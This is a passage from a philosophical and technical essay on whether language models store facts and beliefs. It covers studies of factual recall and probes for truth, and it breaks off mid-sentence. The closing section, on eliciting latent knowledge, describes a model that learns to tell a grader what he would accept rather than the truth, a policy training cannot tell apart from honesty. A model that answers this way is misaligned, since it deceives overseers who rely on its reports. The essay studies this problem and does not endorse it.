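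This reply is too demanding, because it requires a single kind of state both to last for years and to be active only on some occasions. Egan points out that standing and occurrent beliefs needn't have the same explanation. A network that reasoned in several steps could produce the activation pattern for the cancelled train without producing the one for the closed hotel. We would then know which belief it had used, even if all its beliefs shared the same weights. Network A can't settle the matter, because it evaluates one proposition at a time and never draws a conclusion from several.

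Discrete activations would therefore be enough for Clouseau, but not for Henry, who lost a belief that he wasn't using at the time. His case requires that some change to the weights could remove one belief without changing the others. If there is such a change, the belief is functionally discrete, even if it isn't stored in a separate part of the network.

We can subtract one pattern from the four-unit network because its weights are simple sums, but we can't assume that every network allows this. Network A learned through many small corrections, each made to weights that earlier corrections for other propositions had already changed, so it has no column to subtract. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden discrete code in such a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to their critics to show that one exists. That is fair, but it makes the first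 step of their argument an empirical claim about a particular network, and examining its weights one at a time can't establish that claim.

### How much does ordinary talk of belief assume?

Egan thinks the argument fails even if no such code exists, because nothing in our ordinary idea of belief requires beliefs to correspond to discrete parts of a network. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. The gene has a distinct role in genetics as a cause of the disease, even though the complicated chemical structure that makes it up may have no special significance in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be discrete in psychology even if the units and weights that realise it don't form a natural group in a theory of networks.

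As evidence, Egan notes that by about age six, children are good at explaining what others do in terms of beliefs and desires, but show no sign of having a view about how the brain realises these states. Adults disagree about how it does so, or have no idea, and still mostly agree on who believes what. She concludes that we ordinarily take beliefs to be internal states that have content and cause behaviour, and that we assume nothing more about how they work.

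She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists operate it by remote control. Her view still implies that the robot has no beliefs of its own, because its behaviour doesn't come from internal states of the right kind. A pure dispositionalist who looked only at behaviour would have trouble explaining why the robot lacks beliefs.

Egan also qualifies the example of Henry. If Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone, so strictly speaking, people may never lose exactly one belief. This makes it harder to say what counts as successfully removing a fact from a person or a language model, since some of what follows from the fact should be removed too.

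Clark goes further than Egan. *Dealing in Futures* argues that when we say what someone believes, we describe the abilities of a whole person, and these may depend on many specialised systems in the brain. Brain damage can cause very odd and specific deficits, which suggests that these systems don't divide up the world as our ordinary vocabulary does. Clark thinks it is a mistake to look for one state inside the person that matches each belief.

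This also helps answer another argument by Ramsey and colleagues. Countless different networks could encode the fact that dogs have fur, and they needn't share any feature describable in a theory of networks. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that people who believe this fact wouldn't form a genuine psychological kind. But Clark, in *Beyond Eliminativism*, points out that a good high-level description can group together physically very different mechanisms. Clocks, for example, can run on springs, pendulums or quartz crystals.

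Stich himself later gave up the last step of the argument, from the claim that our ordinary theory of belief is false to the conclusion that there are no beliefs. That step requires knowing how wrong a theory can be before its terms stop referring to anything. If a few mistakes are enough, almost nothing that scientists now talk about exists, since every theory probably contains some errors. If even very large errors are almost never enough, we could say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. Stich came to doubt that there is a correct standard between these extremes, and therefore that "there are no beliefs" is definitely true or definitely false.

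### The governor of a steam engine

Ramsey and colleagues and most of their critics agree that a network like theirs represents things. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that much of cognition may not involve representations at all, and he illustrated the idea with the centrifugal governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

Bechtel's *Dynamics and Decomposition* describes James Watt's centrifugal governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The governor has hinged arms on a spindle that turns with the engine's flywheel. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage starts to close the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens again. Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and then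 adjust the valve.

In Watt's governor, the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine affect each other at the same time, rather than through these steps, so a natural way to describe them is with a pair of equations for how each changes over time. Van Gelder thought that once we had such equations, calling the angle a representation of the speed would add nothing. The two are correlated, but many things are correlated without one representing the other. He proposed thinking of minds as more like the governor than like a computer.

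Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that dynamical models still contain representations, which he understands as states that stand in for something else. In the governor, the angle of the arms stands in for the speed of the flywheel. It meets the two conditions on which most theories of representation agree, because it carries information about the speed and the governor uses that information to control the valve. The angle can also be wrong. If the spindle slipped, the arms would drop and the valve would open even though the engine was running fast. We can call this an error because the governor has a function. Bechtel's reply seems right, and it is compatible with the equations, since a state can appear in an equation and also represent something.

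Dynamical descriptions are also compatible with stored traces. Hopfield describes his network as a system whose state flows towards stable points. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, which determine where those points are.

The governor has no memory of the engine's speed and doesn't need one, because the engine keeps supplying it. The angle of the governor's arms is an occurrent state that depends on how fast the engine has just been turning. This makes the governor a poor model for knowledge of facts. The prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain "Paris", so a language model's answer has to depend on something that was already in the model.

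## Models trained on known facts: where the facts end up

Ramsey and colleagues chose the 16 propositions that Network A learned, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. Nobody knows exactly what a commercial language model was trained on. If the model can name Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have extracted the answer from a biography, or its training data may have included the same question and answer from a quiz site. Deleting the question from the training data wouldn't show which happened, because a reworded or French version could remain.

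In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, so general knowledge couldn't help a model guess them. If such a model reliably gives the right answers, its weights must carry information it got from training. The experimenters also know how often each fact appeared in the training data, and in what words.

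### Facts that a model can recite but not use

In the simplest version, each person had one biography of six sentences, with the sentences always in the same order. After a model had learned to reproduce the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li trained it further on questions and answers about half the people, then tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies it could also reproduce. Its accuracy was close to zero. Larger models, longer training and different settings for the second stage didn't help.

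Accuracy rose sharply when each person had several biographies in different words, or when the sentences came in random order. Mixing the questions into training from the start also helped. A model trained this way, with one biography per person and questions about half the people, correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to look for the cause. The model's activations at a person's name carried nearly all the facts about that person when the training text varied, but otherwise the information was spread over the other words of the biography. A likely explanation is that the words before the birth city in a person's biography were always the same, so the model could predict the city from any combination of them, whereas a question supplies the name without the rest of the biography.

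This resembles the silent engrams in mice, because training has left a state that produces the right response to one cue and not to another. But training taught the mice to fear a particular place, whereas the model may have learned only a string of words. On the view derived from Evans and Davies, knowing a fact requires a common cause behind the answers to different wordings, and the model seems to lack one. It is probably better to say that the model has a trace of the sentence than of the fact.

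### Pairings in a matrix

An associative memory is the simplest account of how weights could hold random facts. Each input x has a vector eₓ and each answer y has a vector u_y, and nothing about these vectors reflects which answer goes with which input. The pairings are all in one matrix,

W = Σ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

where f(x) is the right answer for x. Multiplying W by the vector for one input gives the vector for its answer, plus some of every other answer in proportion to how much the inputs overlap. Hopfield's weights are a similar sum, except that he paired each pattern with itself.

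Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a matrix with d rows and d columns can store close to d² pairings of inputs with answers, up to logarithmic factors, if the vectors are random and each input has a different answer. If the vectors are at right angles to each other, it can store only d. Letting the vectors overlap makes room for more pairings because the right answer only has to score higher than the others, but every weight then contributes to many pairings.

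Nichani and colleagues also studied a small transformer that had to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. They proved that it can be perfectly accurate if either its attention weights or its MLP weights are numerous enough to hold all the facts. The task therefore doesn't determine which part holds them. In a simplified version of the model, they found a stage of training when the output depended only on the relation. At this stage, a model would answer a question about France's capital with a capital, but not necessarily Paris.

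### Three people and two relations

Suppose that a model has to learn where three invented people were born and where they work.

| Person | Born in | Works in | Geometric embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Oslo | Lima | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Tomas | Lima | Cairo | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Ines | Cairo | Oslo | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) |

An associative memory doesn't use the last column. Each person and each relation has an arbitrary unit vector, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other. The MLP has six neurons, one for each fact. A neuron's key is the sum of the vectors for its person and its relation, its value is the city, and the function f squares its input. This simplifies a construction by Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*.

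When someone asks where Mira was born, the neuron for that fact matches both parts of the question, so it adds an activation of (1 + 1)² = 4 to the score for Oslo. The neurons for Mira's workplace and Tomas's birthplace match one part each and add 1 each to Lima. The neuron for Ines's birthplace also matches one part and adds 1 to Cairo. The model answers "Oslo", which scores 4, against 2 for Lima and 1 for Cairo. Deleting the neuron for Mira's birthplace makes the model answer "Lima" to this question and leaves its other five answers correct.

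*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the answers are already in the subject's embedding, the vector the model first gives to the name. In the table, the first three numbers in each embedding encode the birthplace and the last three encode the workplace. The MLP only has to select the relevant half, which it can do with one neuron for each of the six positions. Each neuron takes the number at its position, adds 1 if the question concerns its half of the embedding, subtracts 1, and turns any negative result into zero. When the question is where Mira was born, the first three neurons output 1, 0 and 0, the code for Oslo, and the last three output 0.

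No neuron in this MLP is specific to Mira, and the same six neurons would work for any number of people who were born and work in these cities. Deleting the first neuron would make the model unable to report that anyone was born in Oslo. An experimenter who deleted only MLP neurons might conclude that the facts were distributed, even though each fact has its own place in the embedding table. That table is also made of weights, so on the geometric account each fact is still a stored trace rather than just a disposition to answer, but the trace is in the embeddings instead of the MLP.

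Ravfogel and colleagues describe the embedding in a trained model as a superposition, a sum of vectors, one for each of the subject's attributes. The codes therefore needn't occupy separate halves of the embedding.

### How large an embedding has to be

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that embeddings of 6R log N + 1 numbers, along with an MLP whose width is also of order R log N, are enough for N subjects and R relations. The factor R appears because each subject has one answer per relation. The logarithm appears because N possible answers can have codes that hardly overlap even if each code is only about log N numbers long. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only a fixed amount to the length of each embedding.

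This makes the MLP much smaller but doesn't compress the facts. The table of N embeddings contains on the order of NR log N numbers, and the total number of weights is similar to that of an associative memory.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether ordinary training produces this arrangement. When training could change the embeddings, 128 numbers per embedding were enough for perfect recall of up to 16 relations. When the embeddings were fixed at random values, 16 relations required 512 numbers per embedding. They also varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with eight relations. The smallest adequate size for trainable embeddings grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With fixed embeddings and an MLP of constant width, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects.

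### Replacing the embeddings, or replacing the MLP

If the MLP only selects, it should work equally well with facts it wasn't trained on. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by freezing a trained model and drawing a new set of random facts. For each relation, they had already fitted a linear map that recovered a subject's attribute from its embedding. They used these maps to calculate an embedding for each subject that would encode the new answers, and replaced the old embedding with it. Without further training, the model answered questions about the new facts with substantial accuracy.

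An MLP that stored the old pairings should have failed. In models trained with fixed random embeddings, where the facts had to be in the other weights, the same procedure left accuracy near chance. Together, these results are good evidence that the facts were in different places in the two kinds of model.

The models' mistakes also differed. When embeddings of 48 numbers had to hold 16 relations, accuracy fell to 59%, and in 84% of the errors the model gave another attribute of the right subject. Random wrong answers would do this 0.37% of the time. A model with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy made this mistake in 39% of its errors. An overloaded model's errors can therefore provide some evidence about its mechanism, even if two models that answer everything correctly can't be distinguished by their answers.

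Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, did the opposite experiment. They made MLPs that store chosen facts, either by calculating the weights or by training them, then kept the MLP fixed while training the rest of a one-layer transformer. In one test, they changed 10% of the model's facts about who wrote which book by swapping in an MLP that stored the revised set, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The model scored 0.999 on a measure that combines giving the new answers, giving them when the prompt is reworded, and keeping the old answers for unchanged facts.

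These experiments don't conflict. Garcia and colleagues put the facts in the MLP and were able to replace them there, while Ravfogel and colleagues let the embeddings change and found the facts in the embeddings. The results show where a transformer can hold facts under certain conditions, but not where a model trained on ordinary text holds them.

Garcia and colleagues also proved that, given enough stored examples, an MLP's output can be rewritten exactly as a sum with one term for each example. The same rewriting works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, including inputs that were not in the training data. The sum correctly describes what the MLP computes, but it doesn't recover what each training example did to the weights, so it doesn't provide the separate contributions that Network A lacked.

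### From pairings to geometry during training

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the idea that networks use geometry because they run out of room to store pairings separately. They trained models on graphs in which many separate chains of nodes start from one central node. Each training example contained only a pair of neighbouring nodes, yet the embeddings of the first and last nodes in a chain ended up close together.

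This arrangement helps models connect nodes that are far apart in a chain. In another experiment, models were also trained to name the first node of a chain when given its last. On chains left out of this part of the training, accuracy reached 100% in some graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. A model that stored only pairings would have to look up each node's neighbour in turn, up to ten times, without having been trained on the intermediate steps.

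On small graphs, the same networks could learn all the pairs with their embeddings fixed, so they had enough capacity for an associative memory. On a tiny graph of this kind, an associative memory formed first, with the pairings in place after two steps of training, while the geometry took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues traced the geometry in a simpler network to training's tendency to favour broad patterns in the data, but they leave open why it develops in transformers.

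A fact's location may thus depend on when one looks. The experiments also complicate the representationalist's distinction between a stored core of beliefs and what a person could derive from it. The weights came to encode that two nodes belong to the same chain, though no training example stated this. If a trace of a fact has to come from learning that fact, the model has traces of the pairs but not of the nodes' membership in the same chain.

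### Do pretrained models work this way?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for similar structure in five pretrained models with between half a billion and 14 billion parameters. They tested three of the models on facts from Wikipedia that each model knew. A linear map from the activations at the end of a subject's name ranked the first token of the right answer above every other token in 53–55% of cases. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right in 14–18% of cases.

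They describe these checks as preliminary, and the evidence is only correlational. The signal was much weaker in the embeddings than in later layers, and it peaked about three quarters of the way through the models. Names often consist of several tokens, so no single embedding could hold everything about a person. But if the attributes appear only in later layers, the weights of earlier layers must have supplied some of them. Those weights could be an associative memory from which later layers select. The synthetic tests used random facts, whereas real facts have regularities that a model can exploit, such as that most people born in Oslo speak Norwegian.

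### How many facts fit

Specifying one birth city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. In later work on synthetic biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li found that well-trained models hold about two bits per parameter, so a birth city uses the capacity of about four parameters. This average describes how much a model can store but doesn't show where it stores the city, which need not be in any particular four parameters.

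Nichani and colleagues had shown in theory that capacity could grow almost in proportion to the number of parameters. Garcia and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap with an MLP constructed without training. It stores F facts using on the order of F log F weights, which matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. Their best version still needed about six to ten times as many weights as an MLP trained in the usual way, so trained MLPs still store facts more efficiently than any designed so far.

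### When a stored fact becomes readable

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it answers. In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 invented biographies. After each loop, they tried to read a person's attributes from the activations with a small decoder. They fitted the decoder on some of the people in the biographies and tested it on others. For people the model had not been trained on, the decoder did worse than guessing, so it wasn't supplying the facts itself.

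By the last loop, nearly all the information was readable however many people the model had learned about. But models that held more facts needed more loops to get there. In four-loop models, the decoder reached 95% of its final score after 2.0 loops for 20,000 people, 3.0 for 50,000 and 3.8 for 100,000. The activations distinguished individual people from the first loop, and came to group them by their attributes afterwards.

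Every loop uses the same weights, so finding that a fact is readable only after the third loop does not show that it is stored there. In ordinary transformers, a fact that first becomes readable at layer 20 may also depend on weights in many earlier layers. The delay does not measure how well the model has stored the fact, either. When Massoli and colleagues trained models to answer after every loop, with a separate readout for each, almost everything was readable after the first loop in all eight settings they tried.

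They also examined a looped model that had learned to follow chains of facts, such as going from one entity to a related one ten times in a row. They replaced the part of the activations that encoded an intermediate entity with the corresponding part from another chain. When they did this after the first loop, the model gave the answer implied by the new entity 79–97% of the time. When the replacement came from a chain that had reached the same entity by another route, the model kept its original answer more than 99% of the time. An occurrent state representing the entity therefore caused the next steps, whatever form the stored facts took in the weights.

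### From a fact back to the documents

Training-data attribution means trying to identify the documents that led a model to give a particular answer. The most direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but this takes far too much computation to repeat for every document in a large collection. Influence functions instead estimate how an answer would change if a document had counted slightly more or less in training. They do this using gradients, which measure how small changes to the weights would affect the model's error. Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, and Chang and colleagues studied attribution for the main stage of training in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024).

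A training document can influence a model's answer without stating that answer. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when they gave varied biographies to only some of their invented people, the model also became much better at answering questions about the rest. The varied biographies helped cause these correct answers even though they didn't mention the people in question. Searching for documents that contain the fact would miss these biographies and might find documents that made no difference.

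Martin and Deutscher held that remembering requires a past experience to have helped produce a state that later helps produce the recollection. Experiments with invented facts show that the training text as a whole meets a weak version of this requirement, since the model could only have guessed Mira's birthplace if no text had mentioned it. This is harder to show for a single document. If fifty documents state her birthplace, removing any one of them may not change the model's answer, even though all of them contributed. An estimate based on small changes may give each document some credit, but it concerns a counterfactual near the end of training and doesn't track how each document changed the weights throughout training. Attribution can therefore support a claim about causal history, but it doesn't find the trace, the state that connects a document to an answer.

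As with Robins's argument, uncertainty about the source matters less for knowledge of facts than for memory of events. The embeddings that Ravfogel and colleagues calculated for their frozen model are a harder case. They let the model answer questions about facts that were not in its training data. The embeddings are a categorical basis for the model's new dispositions, and the experimenters' calculation is an identifiable cause of the model having each fact. Whether the embeddings are also traces depends on whether writing a fact into a model counts as learning.

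## Probing: what reading a model's activations can show

The small decoders that recovered birthplaces from models trained on invented biographies were probes. Researchers also use probes on ordinary language models, for which nobody has a full list of the facts in the training data. They hope to use many of these probes to tell, from the activations alone, whether a model takes a sentence to be true.

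### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for truth, we collect a few thousand sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" and label each one true or false. We run the model on each sentence separately and record the vector x at one layer, usually at the last token, since by then attention can have brought in information from the whole sentence. The vectors that Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) recorded for *Stories in Space* each had 4,096 numbers. A linear probe then calculates

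p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is a vector of the same length as x, b is a single number, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the probe's estimate of the probability that the sentence is true. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, so that p is high for sentences labelled true and low for the others. We can think of w as a direction, and the probe classes a sentence as true if its activation lies far enough along that direction.

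The probe has no access to the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to using a brain scan to work out whether someone considering a claim believes it.

A probe's score on its training sentences means very little, because a linear probe given 4,096 numbers per sentence can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 sentences, even a random one. In the same way, a straight line can divide three points in a plane in every possible way unless they lie in a row. Experimenters therefore test probes on sentences left out of the training data. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used about 55% of their data for training, 20% for calibration and 25% for testing.

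### Control tasks

Testing a probe on new sentences isn't always enough. Suppose a probe learns to predict which continent a city is on from the activation at the city's name. If Lima appears in both the training and test sentences, the activation only has to identify Lima for the probe to succeed. The probe could have learned from its training labels that this pattern goes with South America, even if the language model has no knowledge of continents.

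In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. The experimenter assigns each city a random continent, keeps that label wherever the city appears, and trains a second probe of the same kind on the random labels. The language model can't have learned these assignments, so if the second probe does well on the test sentences, it must have memorised the assignments itself. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two probes' accuracies selectivity. If accuracy is 95% on real continents and 60% on random ones, selectivity is 35 points. If both accuracies were 95%, we would know only that the activations distinguish one city from another.

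Another precaution is to test the probe on cities left out of its training data, as Massoli and colleagues did with the people in their biographies.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used control tasks when they probed how models represent the beliefs of different people. The representations they found had real structure, but changes to the prompt easily disrupted them. So a probe can pass a control task and still detect something fragile. A control task also can't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, or that the labels describe it correctly.

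### A verdict on the sentence in the prompt

A good truth probe might correctly classify the sentence "7,461 + 2,318 = 9,779" as true. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and the model is very unlikely to have stored the answer for each. It is much more plausible that the model does some arithmetic when it processes the sentence, and that only then do its activations distinguish this sum from a wrong one.

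The probe could give exactly the same result for "Paris is in France". Here the model can't work out the answer from the sentence alone, so something in the weights must connect Paris with France. That could be a trace of this fact, or a trace of the fact that Paris is the capital of France, from which the model quickly infers that Paris is in France. Or the model may respond to little more than how often the two names occur together. Any of these would let the model produce a verdict when it receives the sentence, and the probe detects only the verdict.

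A truth probe therefore gives evidence about an occurrent state, which Chalmers would look for in the activations.

Probes for specific attributes can give better evidence of stored knowledge than truth probes can. If the prompt contains only a person's name and a probe recovers the birthplace, that information must have come from the model's weights, provided that the probe hasn't learned the answers itself. A truth probe needs a complete sentence, which already contains the candidate answer, so the model only has to recognise it, like someone who can no longer recite an old phone number but can still pick it out from a list.

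Experiments by Bigelow and colleagues show how quickly a probed state can appear and disappear. They gave a model a story and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. Then they ran the model on the story without any questions and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from its activations, which the probes did well. In one story the rating for happiness fell when the hero dropped into a hole, the rating for sadness rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down, and both changes reversed when he rescued them.

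The weights were the same throughout. If the probes had found stored beliefs about this story, the model would have had to store several incompatible ones and drop them within a page. It makes more sense to say that the weights gave the model a general ability to judge the mood of a story, and that the text determined each particular judgment.

### The search for a truth direction

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find a model's beliefs without telling the probe which sentences were true. They gave it pairs of opposite statements and trained it to make the following quantity small:

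(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the probe gives to the two statements. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The method relies on the assumption that a model's beliefs are consistent in this way and that little else in its activations is.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements labeled true or false. The probes were accurate on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".

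The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's data contained no negations, so they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would give about 50%. The probes failed even when trained on some other negated sentences. The method of Burns and colleagues was also fragile.

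A probe that identifies true sentences only when they lack the word "not" isn't detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that on any usable set of sentences, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to check online, or being believed by most Westerners. Many of these properties are also consistent. If most Westerners believe a statement, they disbelieve its negation, so a probe for Western opinion could satisfy Burns's formula just as well as a probe for truth.

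Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then looked more closely at the geometry. One of their probes subtracts the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones and uses the difference as w. They found that this direction could differ even between statements about cities and their negations. One explanation they considered was that a model represents the truth of each type of sentence linearly but has no single feature for truth.

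In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered a neater explanation, in which two directions do the work. Their model of the activation is roughly

x = m + t·g + t·s·h

where m is an average, t is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector h also separates true from false, but negation reverses it. The directions g and h together span a two-dimensional subspace.

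An example with made-up numbers shows how this could make a probe fail. Let m be zero, g be (1, 0) and h be (0, 1.2). Marks and Tegmark's method, applied only to the first two sentences in the table, gives a probe that points along (1, 1.2).

| Sentence | Truth | Activation | Score along (1, 1.2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 1.2) | 2.44 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −1.2) | −2.44 | −1 |
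| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −1.2) | −0.44 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 1.2) | 0.44 | −1 |

The probe gets both affirmative sentences right by a wide margin and both negated sentences wrong. A probe along (1, 0) gets all four right, but the affirmative sentences give no reason to prefer that direction, because their two numbers always have the same sign.

The second number is positive for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", because it depends only on whether Paris is in France. So the model in this example has one number for the underlying fact and another for the truth of the whole sentence, and a probe trained without negated sentences can't distinguish them.

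This geometry explains the basic failure, but not why Azaria and Mitchell's probes still failed after some training on negated sentences. In the example, two negated sentences would have been enough to correct the direction. The geometry also doesn't address sentences that combine several claims, for which Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers. We would expect this if the model has to assess "A" and "B" before "A and B", and it is further evidence that the model computes the verdict when it processes the sentence.

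### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that researchers had been looking for beliefs in language models without saying what would count as one. The usual ways of measuring belief don't help much. An economist can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that money would motivate it. But researchers can see and change everything inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

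The first is **accuracy**. On questions where we have good reason to expect the model to be right, the representation should mostly be right. Otherwise it couldn't help to explain why the model performs well. Philosophers who interpret a speaker of an unknown language similarly start by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. We can therefore apply this test only to settled questions, and not to questions such as whether humans have free will.

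**Coherence** means that the probe's verdicts fit together. If the probe reports that a model accepts "Paris is in France", it should also report that the model rejects "Paris is not in France". Rewording a sentence shouldn't change the verdict, and the method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Experimenters can test coherence even where they don't know the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other.

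**Uniformity** requires the same representation to work across subjects, so that a probe fitted to sentences about cities also works for sentences about numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion is partly for our convenience. A model could represent truth differently for each topic. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but we would struggle to find them.

The last criterion is **use**, which means that the model should rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. In one example, someone about to go out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. The experimenter then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief about umbrellas. This criterion is hard to apply because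 nobody knows a model's whole procedure. A deceptive model would also do better with true beliefs, but its answers would look quite different.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. They report that large models strongly distinguish true sentences from false ones, and that steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changes the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate across models. Training probes on varied data yielded truth directions that were consistent across domains. The results were especially encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard take their findings to support the view that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts of belief.

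This is much better evidence than accuracy alone, but the finding about uniformity is the easiest to overrate. Suppose that a model represents truth along (1, 0) for sentences about cities and along (0, 1) for sentences about animals, with true sentences at 1 and false ones at −1. A probe trained on both subjects could learn the direction (1, 1), which separates true from false in each, even though the model has no common direction for truth. A stronger test is to train the probe on several subjects and measure its accuracy on one left out of training.

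Coherence bears most directly on whether the model has a settled view, and it was the weakest of the four. People aren't perfectly coherent either, so a moderate result doesn't rule out belief. But a moderately coherent state is a poor guide to what the model believes about any one sentence, which a lie detector has to identify.

Herrmann and Levinstein discuss stability over time but don't make it one of their four criteria. They note that requirements on how beliefs fit together over time are less widely accepted than requirements on beliefs at a single time, and that methods for studying models' internals are still at an early stage. A representation could therefore fully meet all four criteria even if the model had formed it only a moment ago.

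### Changing what the probe counts as true

Dies and colleagues approached stability differently. Their framework, P-StaT ("Perturbation Stability of Truth"), uses probes in one half and prompts in the other. For the probe half, they trained probes on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and word meanings.

Besides true and false statements, they used two kinds that are neither. Synthetic statements contain invented names that should be absent from the training data, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Fictional statements concern things that people have written about, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, the town in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, is in the Pacific Ocean. As a control, they included random vectors distributed similarly to the real activations.

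They first trained a probe to accept only true statements. Then they relabelled one of the other groups as true, retrained the probe, and counted the retractions, which are genuinely true test statements that the probe had accepted before and now rejected. The table shows retractions as a percentage of all true test statements, pooled over the 16 models.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
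|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic statements | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| All fictional statements | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Statements true within a fiction | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

Synthetic statements caused the most retractions in every domain, though for cities they caused hardly more than random vectors did. For word meanings, the first probe had accepted about 70% of the true definitions, and the second rejected nearly half of those.

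Dies and colleagues conclude that models' beliefs are least stable when unfamiliar material is involved, but the probe results support a narrower claim. In this half of the study, the activations were fixed and only the experimenters' labels changed. The retractions therefore measure how the different kinds of statement are arranged in activation space, not changes in a model's beliefs. If invented definitions lie among both the true and the false ones, a linear probe can't count them all as true without misclassifying many of the real ones. Fictional statements lie further away, so the probe can more easily count them as true.

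This still suggests that, for word meanings, these activations don't sharply separate definitions the model has learned from strings of words that merely look like definitions. A truth probe's classifications of statements about word meanings would depend heavily on which borderline examples its designers included, whereas its classifications of statements about cities would change little.

### Training a model to report what it knows

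If beliefs are so hard to read from activations, one might instead train a model to answer honestly and then ask it, but trainers can only reward answers they can check. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the name "eliciting latent knowledge" to the problem of getting a system to report what it knows, including what its trainers can't observe.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this into a mathematical problem. They represent the world as a set of variables that influence one another, and the agent's beliefs as its own model of those variables. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable it is about, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report can be honest without being truthful.

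In one of their examples, trainers teach a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. The engineer judges every piece of code in the training set correctly, but other pieces, with subtle faults, would fool him. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. During training the two policies give the same answers, so they earn the same rewards. They differ only on the code that would fool him, and there is no correct feedback on that code to separate them.

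The impossibility theorem generalises this example. It assumes that:

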